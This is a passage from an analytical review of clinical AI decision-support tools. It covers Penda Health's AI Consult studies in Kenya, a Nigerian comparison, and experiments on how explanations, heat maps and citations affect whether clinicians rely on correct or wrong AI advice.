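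Unlike the sepsis models, AI Consult has no numerical risk score, so Penda set its thresholds by writing definitions of each colour into the prompt, with examples. Penda used one example to get the LLM to return red when vital signs were missing, because a clinician can't choose tests or reach a diagnosis safely without them. At first the LLM also returned red for many missing details of the patient's history. These details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have required clinicians to document visits very differently, so Penda made this threshold more lenient.

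### Faults found in testing and after launch

Penda first planned to check the notes only when the patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and changing them was awkward. Checking each field as the clinician left it gave her the advice early enough to change her mind before telling the patient.

This trigger created a loop. A red alert about the previous field could appear while a clinician was typing her clinical notes. When she clicked to acknowledge it, she left the notes field, and the system treated this as a sign that she had finished. It then checked her half-written notes, found them incomplete and could raise another red alert. Engineers fixed this by making the system ignore clicks that only acknowledged an alert.

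The first design showed only red pop-ups. Testers wanted the tool to flag less serious problems without interrupting clinicians, so Penda added the yellow bell. The design also didn't show when a check had finished without finding a problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick so they would know they could carry on.

Other faults appeared only in real clinics. During the first month, Penda staff who sat with clinicians saw that replies were arriving late because so many clinicians were using the system at once. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average reply then took under three seconds. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because it thought late advice would be hard to act on. According to OpenAI, the system also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

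Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so even a fast alert came too late. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, with its responses hidden. Penda could therefore compare what happened when clinicians saw an alert with how often they resolved a problem on their own.

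The main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference, although the red alerts did not always appear at this stage.

Penda began coaching in March. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers presented real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician with AI Consult received their own left-in-red rate and their ranking, by tenths, among their peers. Many were surprised by their position. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Because Penda improved the software's reliability at around the same time, the fall can't be credited to coaching alone. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse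 again towards the end, so peer comparison did not work for everyone.

The left-in-red rate measures whether clinicians cleared the LLM's red alerts, not whether they treated the patient well. To assess the quality of care, Korom and colleagues asked independent physicians to look for errors in a sample of visits from both groups.

| Last response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
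|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours clearly carried information about diagnosis and treatment, but not about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. However, the physicians saw no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the treatment stayed red. A clinician may have been right to leave those alerts unresolved, yet a ranking by left-in-red rate would count them against her. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates had reached 0%, which is good only if every red alert deserved a change.

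The physicians also found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended in green. The tick solved the problem of clinicians waiting, but it may encourage errors of omission if clinicians take it to mean that the plan is correct. Nobody has tested whether clinicians check their own work less after seeing the tick.

Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The clinicians' notes became longer, so they may have learned to write notes that passed the LLM's checks, though both explanations could be true.

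### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues used the same rollout to study the quality of care in 39,849 visits (the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer errors in ordering tests.

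These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, a difference that would add more than an hour to a day with 20 patients. Most of the extra time came from visits with many checks, where clinicians went back to revise their notes.

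OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, and others worked for Penda. Random allocation and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the results. A more basic weakness is that the physicians judged care from the notes alone, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better documentation of the same care. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

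When called about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten patients answered the call.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about patients in the shadow group. Each set of reports included one death. In the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died. AI Consult had recorded several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. In the AI Consult group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw those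 alerts, because the death came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet record acknowledgements.

The reviewers concluded that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths, and they found no report in which the advice had caused harm. The first conclusion calls for caution because nearly half of all visits in the shadow group produced a red alert, so an alert would often precede a bad outcome by coincidence. The content of these alerts is stronger evidence than their colour, but the reviewers already knew that the patients had died when they judged it.

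### The randomised trial

A second group of researchers then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They added no incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

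The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

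After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. NPR reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult but only 9% of those without it. The Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often in some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison partly measures the difference between clinics. This invented example shows how that can reverse a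 result:

| | Failures with AI Consult | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 93 of 3,000 (3.1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 101 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI Consult does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The trial's adjustment accounted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so a few busy clinicians with high failure rates also had less influence on the result. The paper doesn't give raw failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes the clinics look more alike than they would in the raw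 data.

The trial was too small to show whether AI Consult reduces treatment failure. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Two other factors could have hidden a benefit. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have kept habits they had learned from AI Consult. Patients may also judge treatment differently from physicians. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead some patients to return to a clinic.

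The effect on care was mixed. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the researchers found no clear difference in several decisions, including antibiotics for fever, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM. Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult.

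### One thousand red alerts

In the trial, the family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, whether the clinician followed it and whether that response was justified. They rated 91.8% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified.

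A flow chart published by Agweyu and colleagues shows how these judgements combine:

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least mostly safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| **Responses the panel judged justified** | 180 of 195 | 86 of 573 | 18 of 232 |

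Under-reliance is clearest in the 206 cases where clinicians rejected good advice outright. The panel considered at least 188 of these rejections, about a fifth of all alerts, unjustified.

In most of the unjustified responses, the clinician followed only part of the advice. If these count as under-reliance whenever the advice was good, the total rises to between 63% and 69% of all alerts. Whether they should count depends on which part the clinician left out. She might stop an unnecessary antibiotic, as recommended, but skip a suggested blood test because the patient can't afford it. A panel that reads the notes later may not know why she skipped the test.

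Over-reliance was much rarer. Clinicians fully or partly followed unsafe advice in 25 cases, or 2.5% of all alerts. But only 42 cases involved unsafe advice, so clinicians followed it at least partly in 60% of them. As in the reliance experiments, the rate is much less reassuring than the count. Clinicians had some ability to spot unsafe advice, since they rejected 40% of it compared with 22% of the good advice. However, they fully followed about a fifth of both kinds of advice, and 42 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

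The panel's standard also matters, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. If many of the 918 were appropriate but unnecessary, ignoring them did little harm. The panel seems to have given this possibility little weight, because it judged more than nine in ten rejections unjustified.

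### A comparison with Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test of whether the advice was useful, with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect the patients' care.

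The health workers said the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only about one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer of the revised plans left out a needed medicine or care instruction, but the health workers ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless.

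Three academic doctors who only read the notes saw a larger improvement. They reviewed 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected mainly because the physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed sharply. The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had met the same patients reported a fall of only about four points, which again could have been due to chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better judges, especially of high blood pressure, where much of the disagreement arose. But the physicians knew things about the patients that were not in the notes. Both Kenyan studies also relied on doctors reading notes when they found better diagnoses and treatment plans, so they may share this bias.

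Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify each of the LLM's recommendations by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plans closer, 35% would have moved them further apart and the rest had no clear effect. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plans closer and 34% of those that would have moved them further apart, so they barely distinguished between the two.

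The Nigerian health workers had no red or yellow colours to show them which comments mattered most, and they knew that their plans would not reach the patient. Either difference could explain why they were less selective than the Kenyan clinicians. The benchmarks also differed. The Kenyan panel asked whether advice was safe and appropriate, while the Nigerian researchers asked whether it matched the judgement of a physician who had examined the patient. Some of the advice that the Kenyan panel faulted clinicians for ignoring might have failed the Nigerian test.

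Good advice could also lead to a worse plan. In one Nigerian case, a health worker received LLM advice to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient was tested anyway as part of the study, and the result was positive.

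## What explanations do to clinicians' judgement

AI Consult gives a reason with each alert, and the LLM in the Nigerian study also explained its comments, but the clinicians who read these reasons were poor at telling good advice from bad. Neither study had a group of clinicians who saw the advice without the reasons, so neither can show whether the reasons helped. Other researchers have varied the explanations. Their results differ widely, partly because they use "explanation" for several very different kinds of on-screen information.

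### Types of explanation

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow. A short decision tree, for example, can show the actual steps of its calculation on the screen. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes such models from post hoc explanations, in which a second method approximates what a more complex model did.

Feature weights are a common post hoc explanation. The clinician sees a bar for each piece of patient data, showing how far it raised or lowered the prediction. The usual method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a sepsis model uses only blood pressure and lactate (a blood test), and predicts a 5% risk for the average patient and 35% for this one. It would give 15% with the lactate result alone and 10% with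 the blood pressure alone. Lactate adds 10 percentage points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, and SHAP takes the average, 17.5. Blood pressure gets 12.5 by the same method, and the two weights add up to the 30-point difference. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order.

These weights describe the model rather than the illness, so a large bar for lactate doesn't mean that lowering the patient's lactate would help. The bars also don't show information the model lacks, such as that the patient has just had a seizure, which raises lactate too. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that post hoc explanations are approximations and can be unstable.

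For images, the most common explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most affect the model's output. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a heat map doesn't show what in those areas affected the output. A bright patch over the lower lung could reflect pneumonia, an old scar or the edge of a rib. The paper also cites research in which some methods drew maps that did not depend on the underlying model. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a hip-fracture model may look explainable while things other than the fracture drive its predictions.

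A system can also show similar past cases. Nicolson and colleagues built one that estimates fetal age by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images. Other systems look up similar images only after making a prediction, so those images may have played no part in it. With either kind of system, clinicians can judge whether the cases look alike to them, but they cannot tell which similarities affected the prediction.

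A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the prediction. For example, the counterfactual for a sepsis alert might be that the alert would not have appeared if the patient's lactate had been 2 instead of 4. A nurse who learns that the alert depends on one blood test can have the test repeated. For images, software has to generate an altered picture, and Nicolson and colleagues note that there is little guarantee it will be medically plausible.

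An LLM can explain its answer in ordinary medical language, but the explanation may not match how it produced the answer. For example, it might diagnose pneumonia mainly because the patient is old, but cite a fever and a cough as the reasons. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the real reasons behind a model's output. An unfaithful explanation can still be a sound medical argument. If the fever and cough are in the record and do point to pneumonia, the doctor is right to agree. But she can't tell from the explanation that the LLM would have given the same answer without them.

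### Verification and persuasion

Supporters of explanations argue that clinicians who see the reasons for an alert can spot bad reasons. For example, if a chart explaining an alert from the first Epic Sepsis Model showed "antibiotics ordered" as the longest bar, a doctor would realise at once that the alert was based on her own earlier decision.

Critics argue that an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, including a wrong one, an effect some researchers call the "white box paradox". Suppose the longest bars are fever, a fast pulse and a high white-cell count. These are good reasons to suspect sepsis, but a patient with an inflamed pancreas and no infection can have all three. The nurse would see the same plausible bars whether the alert was true or false, and might accept either more readily.

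Both arguments can be right about different explanations. An explanation helps a clinician reject wrong advice when it lets her check the advice with less work or knowledge than she would otherwise need. A warning that cites an allergy recorded on a particular date does this, because she can open the entry. Showing her the weights behind a sepsis score usually doesn't help, because to check them she would have to know what weights a correct model would give, or examine the patient, which she could have done without the explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a related case for developing ways to verify AI output instead of more ways to explain it.

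The two arguments also imply different experimental results. If explanations help clinicians verify advice, clinicians should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice more often. If explanations only persuade, clinicians should follow advice more often whether it is correct or wrong. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice to distinguish between the two. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, found that explanations improved accuracy, but it included only cases where the advice was correct, so greater persuasion would have produced the same result.

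Reviews of the experiments that did include wrong advice tend to suggest that explanations mainly persuade clinicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. One exception is a study described in another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

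### A visible flaw that clinicians missed

The best-known test of whether explanations expose a faulty model is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023). In 2022 and 2023, the researchers surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, to set a baseline, and six with AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 randomly chosen clinicians saw explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 did not.

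Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw a biased AI's predictions alone, and to 63.9% when they also saw explanations. The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was not biased, clinicians who saw its predictions and explanations were 4.4 points more accurate than without AI.

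The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so clinicians could have seen the flaw. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise what the display was highlighting, know that it had no bearing on the diagnosis, and conclude that the prediction was worthless, not just that the display was imprecise. She would then have had to make the diagnosis herself, because exposing a bad prediction doesn't supply a good one. The most these explanations could be expected to do was bring accuracy back to about 73%.

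### Heat maps and experience

The Milan experiment mentioned earlier, in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time, also found a large benefit from heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, which Filippo Pesapane led and *European Radiology* published in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with an AI's suggested grades, and finally with the grades and heat maps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists.

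When radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision, they followed a wrong grade in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they graded the image first, the rate at which they changed a correct grade to match the AI's wrong one fell similarly, from 33.9% without heat maps to 17.2% with them. The benefit was largest for the least experienced radiologists. The table gives the results for images where the AI's grade came first, with the middle group's figures derived from the totals.

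| Radiologists' experience | Followed wrong grade, no heat map | Followed wrong grade, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 of 60 (42%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Medium | 22 of 60 (37%) | about 10 of 60 (17%) |
| High | 18 of 60 (30%) | about 10 of 60 (17%) |

Each group had two radiologists, so the differences between rows could easily be due to individuals. The overall fall is more convincing, but it may not all be due to the heat maps. Everybody used them last, at least a month after the previous session. The radiologists had already read the same images twice and spent one session with an AI that was often wrong, so they may have learned to distrust it. The effect is also smaller after statistical adjustment. The adjusted odds of following a wrong grade were 44% lower with heat maps, which would correspond to a fall from 36% to about 24%.

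The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. They altered the AI's grade, but the heat map presumably still came from the model's original analysis, so a radiologist could notice that a high grade came with an unremarkable map. When a model makes its own mistake, the grade and the map come from the same faulty calculation and are more likely to match.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study with the same sequence of three readings, in which adding a heat map had almost no benefit. The 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. These are overall accuracies, so the heat map could have helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The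 review rated only 15.7% of the studies it covered at low risk of bias, including this one.

Other evidence fits the idea that less expert clinicians gain more from having things pointed out. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* summarises an earlier German study in which marks on chest X-rays significantly improved readings by emergency and internal medicine doctors but not by radiologists. A mark makes an answer easier to check only for someone who can tell whether the marked spot is abnormal. Presumably, the emergency doctors could tell once they knew where to look, and the radiologists would have looked there anyway.

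### Similar cases and individual differences

Nicolson and colleagues tested their similar-case explanations with nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor. Each clinician estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with the explanation too. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation, but the improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to adopt its estimates. The explanations did little to increase their reliance on the model. Their average weight of advice, which is 0 when a clinician ignores the model's estimate and 1 when they adopt it, was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and this difference was not significant either.

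Individual clinicians changed by large amounts in both directions, which the averages don't show. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians were less accurate with explanations than with the estimate alone. The researchers looked for a characteristic that predicted who benefited, such as age, experience or prior opinion of AI, and found none.

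Some of the clinicians found the explanations confusing, or saw that the model did not estimate fetal age the way they did, which may be why their stated trust in the model, if anything, went down. Their confidence in their own estimates went up slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The task was also unusual because sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than guess its age by eye, so they had little basis for checking the model's estimate or the reasons for it.

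### Written reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled test of LLM explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a third step-by-step reasons for a single diagnosis.

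| LLM output | LLM correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | Followed correct diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers separated cases with a correct explanation from cases with an incorrect one.)

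Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, because they followed more of the LLM's correct diagnoses. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the other group did (last column), which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' argument that the reasons helped radiologists identify the LLM's errors.

The radiologists' response to faulty reasons is even harder to explain if they were checking the reasoning, since errors should have made them more hesitant. When the diagnosis was right, those given step-by-step reasons followed it 94.0% of the time if the reasons contained an error and 90.8% if the reasons were correct. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis once they saw it named and paid little attention to the argument.

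Part of the gain also came from better answers. GPT-4 got 16 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. Since radiologists followed more than 90% of correct diagnoses in this format, that one case could account for up to 4.6 of the 7.2 points. An analysis that adjusted for whether the LLM was right still favoured step-by-step reasons. But when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant effect of the reasons. That comparison used fewer cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

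The list of five looks worse than either alternative. These radiologists followed a wrong first choice in most cases, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses and a list seems like a good way to keep them from fixing on one. The researchers suggest that people stop looking for other options because a list of named ones seems complete. However, the wrong answers were on partly different cases in each format, and some may have been more plausible than others.

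Written reasons seem to persuade people without medical training most. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested several types of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and 21.1% with an LLM's explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation improved their accuracy more than the prediction alone did. In both cases they followed the AI more when they saw the explanation, as we would expect if it persuaded them.

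The physicians were harder to mislead, but they too were no more accurate with LLM explanations than with the prediction alone. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With explanations, however, they were more confident when right and less confident when wrong. That could be useful in practice if a doubtful doctor then asks a colleague or orders a test.

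A primary-care physician knows less about skin lesions than a dermatologist but more than a lay person. Doctors often ask LLMs about fields outside their own, so the results for lay people may be relevant to some of these doctors.

### Citations

A citation should be the easiest explanation to verify, because the clinician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% before seeing the LLM's answer to 82.6% after. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong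 ones.

The researchers then separated the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported the LLM's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct following | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

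The two rates add up to 129%, so these physicians had a real ability to tell good advice from bad. Looking for support in the citations was a reasonable way to do it, because the LLM was right 93% of the time on questions where most of the physicians found a supportive citation, compared with 66% on the others. But when physicians saw apparent support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

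Chanda and colleagues suggest that the passages cited for wrong answers misled physicians because they covered the right disease or drug, even though they could not have supported the answer. It takes seconds to see that a passage is on the right topic and much longer to work out whether it settles the question, so the citation made the answer look easier to verify than it was. The researchers propose testing displays that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

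The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. They also don't prove that the citations caused the physicians to follow the advice. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the LLM's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. To separate the effect of the citations from that of the answer, researchers would have to randomly assign good and bad citations to right and wrong answers.

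The experiment may have made physicians check more than they would at work, because they had to rate every passage before continuing and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use LLMs on complex cases without such requirements. The clinicians typically scanned the text for one detail that confirmed what they thought, then moved on. They engaged more critically with diagrams of the reasoning, which let them compare several factors at a glance, but the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

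### What clinicians prefer and what helps them

Many studies ask clinicians which explanation they like. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, put this question to ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Each doctor looked at ten patients with COVID-19 and an AI prediction of whether the patient needed admission. Each case came with three explanations:

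- SHAP bars for a complex model.
- A small decision tree approximating the same model, which people can read as if-then rules.
- A Bayesian network, a separate model that links the patient's features to the outcome through probabilities and needs no post hoc explanation.

The doctors preferred SHAP, apparently because it was simple. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that exactly half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must have agreed with at least 36 (72%) of the 50 wrong ones.

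The study shows that doctors can give explanations good ratings while accepting most of the wrong predictions that come with them. It doesn't show that the explanations misled them, because no doctor saw the predictions without explanations. The researchers had also put the correct predictions first, so the doctors had reason to trust the AI by the time the errors began. And a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what happened to the patient during the pandemic, when doctors might reasonably have disagreed about whether to admit the same patient.

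Clinicians can also like an explanation without fully understanding it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who praised SHAP's bars and colours and said they could read them quickly. Several were unsure at first what the axes meant, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Many liked the bars because they matched their expectations. Such a match is weak evidence that the model is right about a patient, since it can weigh a blood test as a cardiologist would and still be wrong.

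Acceptance of advice is also a poor measure, because it doesn't show whether the advice was right. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted AI advice more when it came with SHAP bars and a clinical explanation than with SHAP bars only or no explanation. Among senior doctors, the average weight of advice was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and a clinical explanation. This increase could reflect less under-reliance or more over-reliance.

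In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists rated the three kinds of LLM output as about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, by contrast, clinicians who said that the similar cases had helped them tended to improve, and those who said otherwise tended to get worse. The study had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence that clinicians know which explanations help them, but it suggests that a hospital could at least let them turn explanations off.

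### Other reasons to explain

Some people defend explanations for reasons other than better decisions. Hildt reviews arguments that explanations support accountability, patients' autonomy and the detection of bias. A doctor responsible for a decision may have to justify it to the patient, to colleagues or in court, and a high score from the computer is a weak justification.

Explanations can also let people contest a decision. Suppose a model advises against an intensive-care bed for an elderly man, and the largest weight is on a dementia diagnosis that somebody entered in his record instead of another patient's. His family could spot this error from the weights but not from the score alone. Such a case could matter a great deal to the patient but barely affect the average accuracy that experiments measure.

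The law only partly supports this idea. The European Union's data protection rules entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. In medicine, a clinician usually makes the final decision, so those rules often don't apply. Human review, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

Accountability and contestability depend on the explanation being faithful to how the model reached its answer. If an LLM writes a reasonable justification that had nothing to do with its answer, the family would be contesting the wrong thing, and the hospital's record of the decision would be misleading. This argument therefore favours models simple enough to understand directly over post hoc explanations or reasons written by an LLM.

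The case for using explanations to detect bias is stronger for hospitals and developers than for the treating clinician. A clinician can easily dismiss one heat map that highlights bone as a quirk, but an engineer who sees the same pattern in hundreds of elderly patients has good evidence of a fault and can investigate it without a patient waiting.

Hildt also considers whether a lack of explanations causes under-reliance. In Copenhagen, a model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to probable cardiac arrests. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomised trial its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. The alerts came without reasons, so dispatchers could not tell whether to believe them. Hildt thinks explanations might have helped, but acknowledges that nobody has studied why the dispatchers hesitated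 to act on the alerts. Poor training or the model's many false alarms could also be responsible.

Sceptics reply that thorough testing of a model would achieve most of what people want from explanations. Testing can establish how often the model is wrong and for which kinds of patient, but the man's family couldn't learn from it that the model used somebody else's diagnosis.

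## What time pressure does to reliance

Clinicians can use an explanation or a citation to check advice only if they have time to look at it. Most researchers who study time pressure create it with an on-screen timer, but clinicians run short of time in several other ways, which can affect reliance differently.

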